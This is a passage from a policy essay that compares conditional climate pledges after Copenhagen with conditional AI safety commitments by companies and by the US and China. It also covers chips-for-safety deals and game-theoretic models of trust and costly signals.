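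Under OpenAI's own conditions, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally able model that blocks 40 per cent. An attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness prevents little harm, and OpenAI might decide that blocking 60 per cent is enough. This reasoning is reasonable for a single company, but it lets the rival's 40 per cent determine how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards, and any other company with the same rule could lower its own in response. Fortune (2025) reported that the short public version of OpenAI's rule, "we may adjust our requirements"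 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, drew criticism at the time. The passage may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyber abilities.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would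 set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described a political climate hostile to regulation and a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. For example, the highest security standard in a RAND report is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". These problems would remain even if every competitor were careful, so the change is imperfect evidence of downward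 matching.

Anthropic's new policy has a floor and a conditional part. It lists what the company plans to do regardless of other companies, alongside what the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require much tighter security.

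An appendix then makes some of the more ambitious measures depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall caution, and will delay its own work until it can. If four competitors meet the standard and a fifth doesn't, the condition fails, so the least careful company has the veto that Underdal attributed to the least enthusiastic state. The appendix separately covers periods when Anthropic has a significant lead.

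The appendix also contains a rule under which a single competitor can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. According to its version history, the company has stated explicitly since April 2026 that it may pause even when none of these conditions applies. The July wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, so outsiders can't know it in advance.

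These texts are permissions and plans, which are weaker evidence than a company actually cutting a safeguard because a rival had. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and both companies paused training in July without waiting for competitors. The best evidence of matching in practice is of companies raising their standards. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, which Anthropic had adopted unconditionally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raised the opposite worry after the 2026 change: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

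### The same claim about states

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks governments are already lowering their safety oversight of AI to match each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds the US reluctant to impose strict limits "absent comparable commitments by adversaries". His examples include President Trump's decision to rescind the previous administration's AI order and Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

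For China, Abiri points to the 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing before release but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He sees the same caution in diplomacy. Washington has rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore it, and Beijing has warned against any framework that might contain its progress. According to Abiri, the only binding commitment governments made when they signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

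The American half of this is well documented, because officials and companies have said openly that they oppose regulation for fear of China. The Chinese half is less certain. Abiri admits that he has to infer motives from public messages and rule changes, and the 2023 changes don't show that Beijing was responding to lax American regulation. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has since built the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. A government that only matched its rival's level would not have done that, although many of those rules protect the state's control of information and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

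Abiri mainly argues that the sacrifice isn't worth making. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows development substantially, and if being first makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption by citing a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If he is right, a government loses less from a month of restraint than it thinks, and persuading it of this would raise both its floor and the longest slowdown it would accept. But a government that expects AI to speed up its own research may believe that even a lead of a few months would be decisive, and the narrowing of the gap in 2024 doesn't refute that.

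### Getting round the veto

Hovi and Sprinz set out four exceptions to Underdal's law. The simplest is majority voting. In the late 1980s, European governments were deadlocked over requiring catalytic converters in small cars because too many of them opposed it. They adopted an ambitious standard once a majority was enough. Such cases are fairly rare. In the environmental agreements Hovi and Sprinz looked at, members used unanimity or consensus in practice 79 per cent of the time. With only two countries, neither can be outvoted, so this exception doesn't apply to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

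A veto can also protect an ambitious measure once it exists. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them required nine votes and no veto, so the most enthusiastic permanent member, rather than the least, could decide whether they continued. Hovi and Sprinz add that a unanimity rule can defeat attempts to weaken an institution, as when Britain failed in 1996–97 to win support for curbs on the European Court of Justice.

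If an AI slowdown continued until both countries agreed to end it, A, the country more willing to slow down, could prolong it by withholding agreement. B would foresee this and might refuse to join. Even if B joined, A would have this power only if leaving were difficult, since B could otherwise withdraw. If the slowdown were instead a cap that expired after twelve months, B could end it by refusing to renew, because renewal requires both countries' consent.

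The order of decisions can matter as well. Suppose A proposes a longer measure and B a shorter one, and both prefer either measure to the status quo. If they vote on B's proposal first, A can veto it, knowing that B will then accept A's proposal rather than keep the status quo. If they vote on A's first, B can veto it for the same reason. However, no chairman sets the agenda when two governments negotiate as equals, and A would need to be sure that B preferred the longer measure to no deal.

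Underdal accepted in 1998 that only indispensable parties have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took effect even though the US had repudiated it. This leaves room for coalitions of willing states. Victor (2006) argued in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* that the way to get past Underdal's law is to negotiate among a small number of the most important countries. In AI, that group is already about as small as it can get, and its two main members, the US and China, disagree. The US and its allies could slow down together, but China would still be free to continue.

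A coalition can still put pressure on a country that stays outside. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large power plants, and every member had a veto. The others compensated Britain's former partners until Britain stood alone, and it eventually gave way. Hovi and Sprinz stress that this happened inside an institution where an isolated government has to decide whether to keep holding out. The US and China have no such institution between them, and neither needs the support of many partners to train a model.

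### Paying with chips

The remaining option is side payments, which Underdal also accepted as a way to move a reluctant party. In the worked example, going from no deal to four months each would leave B worse off by 3.5 and A better off by 8.5. If A could give B something worth more than 3.5 to B, at a loss to itself of less than 8.5, both would come out ahead.

The incentive usually proposed is access to computer chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, defines "chips for safety" as a deal in which the US eases export controls on advanced AI chips and China commits to stronger safety measures in return. China clearly wants the chips. At the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted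 the controls lifted. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) also reported that Beijing was frustrated with the controls.

There is a decent case for such a trade. It offers China something it values, and the US could supply it in instalments, making each shipment only after proof that China had kept its latest promise. The US may also be giving up less than it seems. Abiri argues that export controls have pushed Chinese developers to do more with less computing power, which would mean that the US is protecting a shrinking advantage. A related proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would use market access to reward companies for building safety and security features into their chips. But it covers only allied and neutral countries, and excludes China because of the risk that it would get round the features.

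Chips are a problematic incentive for a slowdown because a country that receives them can train larger models, which the slowdown is supposed to prevent. If China broke the deal after a year, the US could stop further shipments but couldn't recall the chips it had already sent. In the example, A might lose more by sending the chips than the 8.5 it stands to gain. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have far less computing power because of the controls, so the US would be giving up a real advantage.

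An American president might also be unable to keep a promise to ease the controls. In December 2025 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would bar the government from easing them for 30 months, as TechInformed reported. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider the chance that Congress would block the second round of easing after China had done its part in return.

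Singer thinks that the US should reject a chips-for-safety deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe is a hard and changing problem, and that a government that works on it as a half-hearted concession won't make real progress. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to talk about, he would walk away.

His objection is strong for research and testing, where a reluctant laboratory can make only a token effort without outsiders noticing. It is weaker for a limit on the size of training runs, because if inspectors can count the chips in use, it matters little whether the country obeying the limit believes in it. Side payments therefore make most sense for measures that outsiders can check, but extra chips would also make those measures easier to break.

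Sheehan would rather have each country take safety measures for its own reasons and share some of what it learns. As Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out, under this approach neither side would restrain its development just because the other does or offers a concession. In the example, A would stay at three months and B at one, unless the exchange changed their minds or lowered their costs. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. If shared techniques halved the cost of restraint to B, it would do two months instead of one without any bargaining.

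## Conditional climate pledges and whether their conditions were ever met

In climate negotiations, governments have pledged both to act for their own reasons and to act only if others do. In December 2009 they met in Copenhagen to negotiate a new climate treaty and produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short, nonbinding text. Each government then told the UN what it would do about its emissions by 2020. Several submitted two targets, a lower one that they would meet anyway and a higher one that depended on what other countries did.

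### The offers made around Copenhagen

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) collected the pledges, and the wording in the table comes from its *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2011).

| | Floor for 2020 | Higher target | Condition for the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Other developed countries "commit themselves to comparable emission reductions"; developing countries "contribute adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities" |
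| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15% | A global agreement in which "major developing economies commit to substantially restraining their emissions"; advanced economies "take on commitments comparable to Australia's" |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | 25% | "an ambitious global deal capable of stabilizing" greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | A global agreement in which "major-emitting Parties agree on emission reductions in line with" a 2 °C limit on warming |
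| New Zealand | None at first | 10–20% below 1990 | A "comprehensive global agreement" that puts the world on a 2 °C path, in which developed countries "make comparable efforts to those of New Zealand" and large developing ones act "fully commensurate with their respective capabilities", with rules for forestry and a carbon market |
| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | "a fair and effective international framework in which all major economies participate", plus "agreement by those economies on ambitious targets" |

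Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland attached nearly the same condition to their pledges as the EU did. All these pledges came from rich countries and depended on emissions cuts elsewhere, so they resemble a reciprocal AI pledge more closely than most climate pledges do.

The conditional pledges don't define a "comparable" cut or an adequate contribution, and people can disagree about which targets are "ambitious". Japan also required every major economy to take part, so the least willing one could prevent the condition from being met, as Underdal's law predicts. Because Japan and New Zealand offered no unconditional minimum, they had promised nothing if the talks failed.

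Canada tied its pledge most closely to a single country. It promised to cut emissions by 17 per cent from 2005 levels, "to be aligned with" whatever target the US finally enacted. The American target, also 17 per cent, assumed that other large emitters would submit plans by 31 January 2010. This condition was easy to meet, since even a weak plan counted. The harder condition was domestic, because the target came from a climate bill that Congress had yet to pass. Congress never passed it, but the Obama administration kept the target and relied on its existing powers.

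### Europe judges its own condition

The EU itself decided whether other countries had done enough. Its heads of government set the condition, and its executive, the European Commission, assessed whether it had been met. In May 2010 the Commission published a study of the costs and benefits of a 30 per cent emissions cut, and stated that the conditions "have not been met" (European Commission, 2010). That October, environment ministers resolved only to keep examining the options (Council of the European Union, *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions*, 2010).

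The offer was still open in June 2014, when ministers met in Bonn to review their targets. Chiew and Bose covered the meeting for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, in *Concerns over no 'revisit' of mitigation ambition by developed countries*. The EU and Norway repeated their conditions, and no developed country raised its target. Liberia's deputy minister, speaking for the least developed countries, asked developed countries to drop their conditions. China's representative, Xie Zhenhua, did not want developed countries to use their targets as a "bargaining chip".

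By then the 30 per cent offer had lost much of its bargaining value, because the EU was already exceeding its unconditional 20 per cent target. The Greek minister who spoke for the EU in Bonn expected its emissions to average 22.8 per cent below the base year over 2013–2020. In 2020 emissions were 34 per cent below 1990 levels, according to a European Environment Agency estimate reported in Debrecen Sun's *EU achieves 20-20-20 climate targets* (2021).

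The EU therefore cut emissions by more than the 30 per cent it had conditionally offered, though it never adopted 30 per cent as its target. The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's effort, since the pandemic lowered emissions in 2020 and the estimate subtracts carbon that forests absorb. Even so, other countries got most or all of the extra cut without giving anything in return. A government that expected this in 2010 had little reason to make concessions for the higher target.

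The EU had also given a different reason for its floor. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) described the original 20 per cent cut as a way to lead the world by showing how to do it. That purpose fits badly with holding back deeper cuts as leverage. A country that wants to show that deep cuts are affordable should make them, but bargaining for something in return gives it a reason to emphasise their cost.

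### Australia asks an independent body

Australia set more detailed conditions, and the Climate Change Authority, an independent agency created by law, had to review the country's targets. The Authority published its assessment of whether the conditions had been met in *Reducing Australia's Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2014), more than four years after Copenhagen. The table lists the government's main conditions and the evidence the Authority used to assess each one.

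| Target | Main tests | Evidence in 2014 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Clear targets from advanced economies and verifiable action by China and India; credible commitments; clear accounting rules | All major emitters had submitted goals for 2020, and a 2011 conference had set up a system to report and check them | Met |
| 15% | World on track for 510–540 parts per million; advanced economies together 15–25% below 1990 | Studies pointed to about 550 parts per million, and to cuts of 12–18% | Unclear |
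| 25% | World on track for 450 parts per million or lower; advanced economies together at least 25% below 1990 | Most studies found the pledges off track, and the advanced economies' total was unlikely to reach 25% | Not met |

Numerical tests reduced disagreement over whether conditions had been met but didn't end it. The Authority wrote that readers might legitimately disagree about the 15 per cent tier. The result depended on what countries would do after 2020, which nobody yet knew. Estimates of the cuts already pledged were also too uncertain to show whether the total met the threshold.

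Business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disputed that the conditions for even the lowest tier had been met. They argued mainly that the big developing economies had not committed to substantial restraint, and that the advanced economies had not committed to cuts comparable with Australia's. The Authority replied that both sets of economies were restraining their emissions, and that those tests applied only to the 15 and 25 per cent tiers. It also corrected a common belief that the conditions required a legally binding treaty.

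The Authority's figures show that whether targets were "comparable" depended on the base year and the measure used. The American target of 17 per cent below 2005 was equal to 20 per cent below the American level in 2000. Australia could truthfully claim to match it by cutting 20 per cent from its own 2000 level or 17 per cent from its 2005 level, but the second cut would leave its emissions only 10 per cent below 2000. Australia's 5 per cent target also looked weak when the Authority compared emissions per person, and more ambitious when it compared each country's target with the emissions otherwise expected.

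The Authority recommended a cut of 15 per cent, plus 4 percentage points from the credit Australia had earned by beating its earlier Kyoto target. It based this partly on what other countries were doing and partly on climate science and cost. It estimated that moving from the 5 per cent target to the new one would slow annual growth in income per person by 0.02 per cent.

Labor had set the conditions in 2009, but a conservative coalition under Tony Abbott took office in September 2013 and refused to change the target. Eco-Business' *Hunt sticks with emissions target* quotes the environment minister's answer to the Authority's draft: "We will consider future targets in 2015." The government again declined to change its target after the final report, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. AFP's *Climate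 body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014) reported that the government had already introduced a bill to abolish the Authority.

The Climate Change Authority survived, but parliament repealed the law behind its review, and its staff shrank by around two-thirds to a dozen people, according to its annual report for 2013–14. Its chairman, Bernie Fraser, later said the recommendation "didn't get much of a run" (RenewEconomy's *Abbott urged to set carbon emission cuts at 30% by 2025*). In a later report, the Authority reviewed the evidence again and stood by its finding that the conditions for going some way beyond 5 per cent had been met.

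Strictly, the Australian government broke no promise. Its policy was not to go above a 5 per cent cut *until* certain conditions were met, which left it free to stay at 5 per cent even after they were. Australia described the next tier to the UN as a cut of "up to" 15 per cent, which a cut of 6 per cent would satisfy. Other countries could read these as offers to do more, but the government could still decide whether to do so.

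### What became of the higher targets

None of the five parties in the table adopted its higher 2020 target in response to matching commitments from other countries. The EU kept its 20 per cent target and Australia its 5 per cent target. Norway was still offering its 40 per cent target on the same conditions in 2014.

New Zealand and Japan adopted unconditional targets, but these were much smaller than their conditional pledges. An updated UNFCCC *Compilation* (2014) lists a firm New Zealand target of 5 per cent, half the bottom of its conditional range, which remained on offer. Japan's target fell from 25 per cent below 1990 levels to 3.8 per cent below 2005 levels. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had put the future of Japanese nuclear power in doubt, and the new target left out any savings from it while the government reviewed its energy policy. Japan's retreat therefore had a large domestic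 cause, and rivals' failure to match its pledge explains at most part of it.

The larger unconditional targets mostly came from governments that no longer waited for other countries to act. Germany set a target of a 40 per cent cut by 2020 and Britain 34 per cent, both in national law or policy, while the EU's conditional offer of 30 per cent went unused. For 2030, the EU set a single unconditional target of 55 per cent as a step towards its own goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Ecologic Institute's *Turning points for the ambition of European climate targets* finds that the EU adopted each of its ten-year targets internally, before the UN decisions it expected.

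Governments still referred to rivals' efforts when defending their targets. When Australia announced a cut of 26–28 per cent for 2030, Hunt, Abbott and Bishop called it "comparable to the targets of other developed countries" in *Joint Media Release with Hon Tony Abbott MP, Prime Minister*. The US and China went further in November 2014 by announcing their next targets together, though neither was carrying out a conditional Copenhagen pledge.

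In every case in the table, the two-level pledge failed as a way to raise targets in step. The conditional offers may still have had some influence, since an offer might have encouraged another country a little without bringing it up to the required level. There is no way to observe what would have happened over the decade without the offers.

### Paris pledges that wait for money

Conditional pledges became far more common under the Paris Agreement, but most of the new ones depend on support. *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2020) found that in 136 of the 168 national plans analysed, governments made their higher targets conditional on money, technology or training. Aklin and colleagues later found more than 120 countries with conditional pledges, in a count that also included conditions on other countries' climate policies.

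Mexico pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent unconditionally and by up to 40 per cent with international cooperation, which included a working carbon market, technical help and finance. A donor could deliver the finance, but the carbon market, which no single country controls, might still not exist.

Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019), a summary of the research by Pauw and colleagues, warns that countries often define the conditions on their pledges poorly. If a country asks for "support" without naming a sum, a donor can't tell when it has paid enough, and the recipient can reply that it needed more. The donor can also send too little and blame the recipient for the missing emissions cuts. A recipient may have a reason to go slowly, because visible success could end the payments.

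There is still a good argument for these conditions. Many of the countries that set them have contributed little to climate change, and a conditional target gives them a claim to support from countries that have contributed a lot. Devpolicy Blog's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019) calls this a "foothold for equity", but warns that it could become a critical weakness of the Paris Agreement if rich countries are unwilling to pay. Its main example is the US, which had cut its climate finance and was planning to leave the agreement.

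The conditional parts of climate pledges add up to a modest amount. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* compares projected warming this century under different assumptions about what governments will carry out.

| What governments carry out | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | Up to 2.8 °C |
| All unconditional pledges | Up to 2.5 °C |
| All unconditional and conditional pledges | Up to 2.3 °C |

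Conditional pledges would lower warming by about 0.2 °C. They would cut 2030 emissions by about 2 billion tonnes, the Mail & Guardian reported from the same study. Without them, emissions would be 12 billion tonnes above a path to 2 °C and 20 billion above a path to 1.5 °C. The table shows a larger reduction, 0.3 °C, between current policies and the unconditional pledges, so governments would lower warming more by carrying out those pledges than by meeting every condition attached to the rest.

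### Whether voters and governments copy one another

A reciprocal pledge assumes that people will accept more restraint if others share it. Surveys give that assumption mixed support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed citizens of the US and 25 other countries. They found that few wanted their country to limit its fossil fuel use if and only if others did, but there was significant support for responding to polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions. Aklin and colleagues, reviewing this work, add that people did not become less willing to act when they heard that other countries were doing too little, but did want more ambitious policies when others did more.

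Later studies disagree about how far this holds. In a survey experiment, Stroik and colleagues found conditional cooperators among American adults but almost none among Chinese respondents. Tvinnereim, Lachapelle and Borick found that reciprocity mattered to Scandinavians but hardly at all to North Americans. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found in experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the US that voters were more willing to support costly policies when other countries adopted them too, and attributed this mainly to a sense of fairness.

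The ten-country study by Aklin and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement. It surveyed more than 10,000 people in October 2021, just before a UN climate summit. Respondents read that the world needed to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030, then said how much their own country should cut. Later they heard about a foreign pledge based on their answer, and answered again. Someone who had chosen 40 per cent might hear that China would cut by 40 per cent regardless of what others did, or by 30 per cent with another 10 if others agreed to the same.

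The second pledge made people less ambitious than the first, although the full amount was the same. Even an unconditional pledge raised their answer only slightly, and only if the pledge (50 per cent, for example) was larger than what they had chosen. Whether the pledge came from a country that respondents thought similar to their own made no consistent difference.

In another part of the study, respondents chose between pairs of pledges that their own government might make. They preferred unconditional cuts up to about 30 per cent, the level the survey described as necessary. For deeper cuts, making the last 10 percentage points of the cut conditional raised support by around 5 percentage points. A leader could use a condition to win support at home for a deeper cut, even if the same condition did not sway foreign voters. The respondents came from online panels and judged hypothetical pledges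 that had no consequences for themselves, so these effects may not hold in a real political campaign.

Aklin and Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, drawing on statistics, archives and interviews with officials. They saw the main obstacle as the fight within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. Australia fits this well. The Authority judged that the conditions for moving beyond 5 per cent had been met, but the party in power opposed the policy.

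Bechtel and colleagues' results are one reply, since the voters they studied did care what other countries were doing. Another is that a free-riding government wouldn't necessarily react to others. In the two-region example earlier, each region chose an effort of 0.3 whatever the other did, because any more would have left it worse off. Both were free-riding, but an observer would have seen two regions ignoring each other. Evidence that governments don't copy one another therefore can't rule out a collective action problem, but it does undermine the idea that a government will raise its own effort just because another has.

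A 2022 study by Rowan, cited by Aklin and colleagues, found that countries made more ambitious Paris pledges after their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not after those partners made more ambitious pledges. If that is right, governments give more weight to other countries' policies than to their pledges.

### Using the climate record for AI

AI pledges would have almost the same problem as Australia's. Suppose the US announced that it would not cap training runs until China had a credible cap. China could adopt one, and the US would still have promised nothing in return. A stronger pledge would be a law that put a US cap into effect within thirty days of an independent panel confirming China's, unless Congress voted to stop it. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, whereas Australia's government only had to leave its target unchanged.

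A condition of "comparable" restraint would also raise the problem of base years, probably in a worse form, because computing power grows much faster than emissions. Suppose the US used 100 units of computing power for training last year and 200 this year, while China used 50 and then 60. If both cut to 20 per cent below this year's level, the US is left with 160 units, well above last year's total, and China with 48, slightly below last year's total. If both cut to 20 per cent below last year's level instead, the US is left with 80 units and China with 40, so the US would give up 60 per cent of its current use and China only a third. Each side would consider a different version fair, so the pledge has to name the base year.

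Other causes of the climate failures matter less between two rivals. The EU was waiting for dozens of governments, and it could always find one that had done too little. An American condition that named only China would leave no third country to blame. The EU also had little to offer. It produced about 11 per cent of the world's emissions in 2009, by the Authority's figures, so cutting its own by another ten percentage points would have lowered the global total by roughly 1 per cent. An American slowdown would be a much larger inducement because it would remove much of the pressure on Chinese developers.

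The EU could cut emissions far more than it had promised without becoming weaker than China, although the Commission worried that factories would move to countries with looser rules. A government that fears falling behind in AI is less likely to carry out the conditional part of its pledge without getting anything in return, as Europe did, and its voters may care more about reciprocity than voters in climate surveys do. The climate findings are a better guide to AI safety tests and research that a country wants anyway, because it has little reason to wait for a rival before doing them.

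AI commitments also leave less time than climate pledges to check conditions and act on the result. Australia took more than four years to determine whether its conditions had been met, and still had six years left to act. A twelve-month cap on AI training would expire more than three years before a review of that length was finished.

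## What a conditional offer tells a suspicious rival

Other countries could take Europe's offer of a 30 per cent emissions cut at face value, since a bluff would have done them little harm. A government that receives a similar offer on AI has more to fear. If China halted its largest training run because the US had promised to do the same, and the US secretly carried on, China might never catch up. A government in that position therefore has to judge the other side's intentions as well as the terms of the offer.

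### Safety measures that look like threats

States often frighten each other without meaning to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also raid foreign coasts and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while the British navy posed no such risk to Germany. But the Germans knew that Britain could cut off their trade and colonies.

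A government that doesn't see how it looks from outside will misread the other side's objections. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any country that complained the treaty was directed against it should remember the Bible's warning that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. On this view, a Soviet protest was evidence of Soviet guilt. Jervis also describes how Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances.

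*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a similar pattern in AI. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that American officials restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds, and considered extra reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned Claude internally. Each side could defend its measures as ordinary caution. Xiao worries that the cycle will undermine the talks both governments had agreed to restart.

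This kind of suspicion can become *race fear*, the belief that the other side will press on no matter what one does. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. It did not mention that neither might build.

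Many Americans leave out the same possibility when they talk about AI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't is pure arms-race fear. People in the industry often defended American strategy on this basis just after telling Thompson they were not experts on China.

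### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain itself too. It brings 1 more than racing if the rival also holds back (4 instead of 3), but 2 less if the rival races (0 instead of 2). In general, if *G* is the gain in the good case and *L* the loss in the bad one, restraint is better when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

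Jervis only ranked the four outcomes, so the two-thirds figure comes from the invented payoffs. The formula shows how the threshold changes with those payoffs.

| Change in the payoffs | *G* | *L* | Restraint is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Being left behind does less harm (1 instead of 0) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Joint restraint is worth more (5 instead of 4) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
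| A joint race is more dangerous (1 instead of 2) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Being left behind is ruinous (−6 instead of 0) | 1 | 8 | 89% |

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else, and the last row shows why. Two governments could still race even if both preferred joint restraint and each thought the other was 80 per cent likely to hold back.

His suggested remedies include inspection and splitting one large deal into a series of small ones. Splitting the deal helps because a government can stop restraining itself after the first betrayal. Smaller stakes alone don't change the threshold, because *G* and *L* shrink together. Suppose the two countries divide the deal into ten equal stages. A willing rival restrains itself in the first stage and then copies the other side's previous move, while an unwilling rival always races. A government that starts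 with restraint, and continues only if its rival matches it, gets 4 in total from a willing rival and 1.8 from an unwilling one. If it races throughout, it gets 2.1 from a willing rival and 2 from an unwilling one. Starting with restraint is now better whenever the rival is more than about 10 per cent likely to be willing.

The fall from 67 to 10 per cent depends on two strong assumptions: that each side can see what the other did in each stage, and that no single stage can give a cheat a decisive lead. A government that expects AI to speed up its own research within months may not accept the second. Still, the example gives some support to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article which argues that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma is usually a good guide to conflict between states. A single-move game makes cooperation look harder than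 it is for governments that can watch each other and change course.

### Offers that cost nothing to make

An offer can also help by changing what the rival believes. Suppose China says it would cap its training runs if the US did. The US doesn't know whether China is willing to keep such a cap or would cheat. The offer should raise US trust only if a willing government is more likely to make it than an unwilling one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that China is willing by the ratio of those two likelihoods. The table shows how large the ratio must be for the US to become two-thirds confident that China is willing.

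| Chance that China is willing, before the offer | Times likelier a willing government must be to make it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 10% | 18 |

An offer such as "We would stop if they did" will often fail this test. A government that expects a refusal can make the offer without giving anything up, and take credit for having tried. Suppose an unwilling government values that credit at 1 and would lose 10 if the rival unexpectedly said yes. It then gains on average from making the offer whenever it thinks a yes is less than 10 per cent likely. Willing and unwilling governments then make the same offer, so the ratio is 1 and the rival learns nothing. Fear of a race makes this worse, because an unwilling government takes less risk in making the offer when it is more confident that the rival will refuse.

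In September 2026 neither Trump nor Xi made even this offer. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump wrote before their summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. This doesn't show that neither would stop under any terms, because an offer that gives up nothing abroad can still be politically damaging at home. Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, so he would have had to explain a change of mind to his supporters.

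A conditional offer is more informative if the rival can accept it and hold the other side to it. If the US passed a law that would start a cap thirty days after China's, a president who meant to cheat would risk exposure soon after China accepted. The same president could offer in a speech to stop "if they did" without that risk.

### Signals that an unwilling state would not send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states that want peace need *costly signals* to prove it to each other. These are steps large enough that an untrustworthy government would not take them, but small enough that a trustworthy one can risk them. His main case is the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile sites under a 1987 treaty and announced the next year that it would cut its forces by half a million troops. A government planning to attack western Europe would have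 had strong reasons to avoid both.

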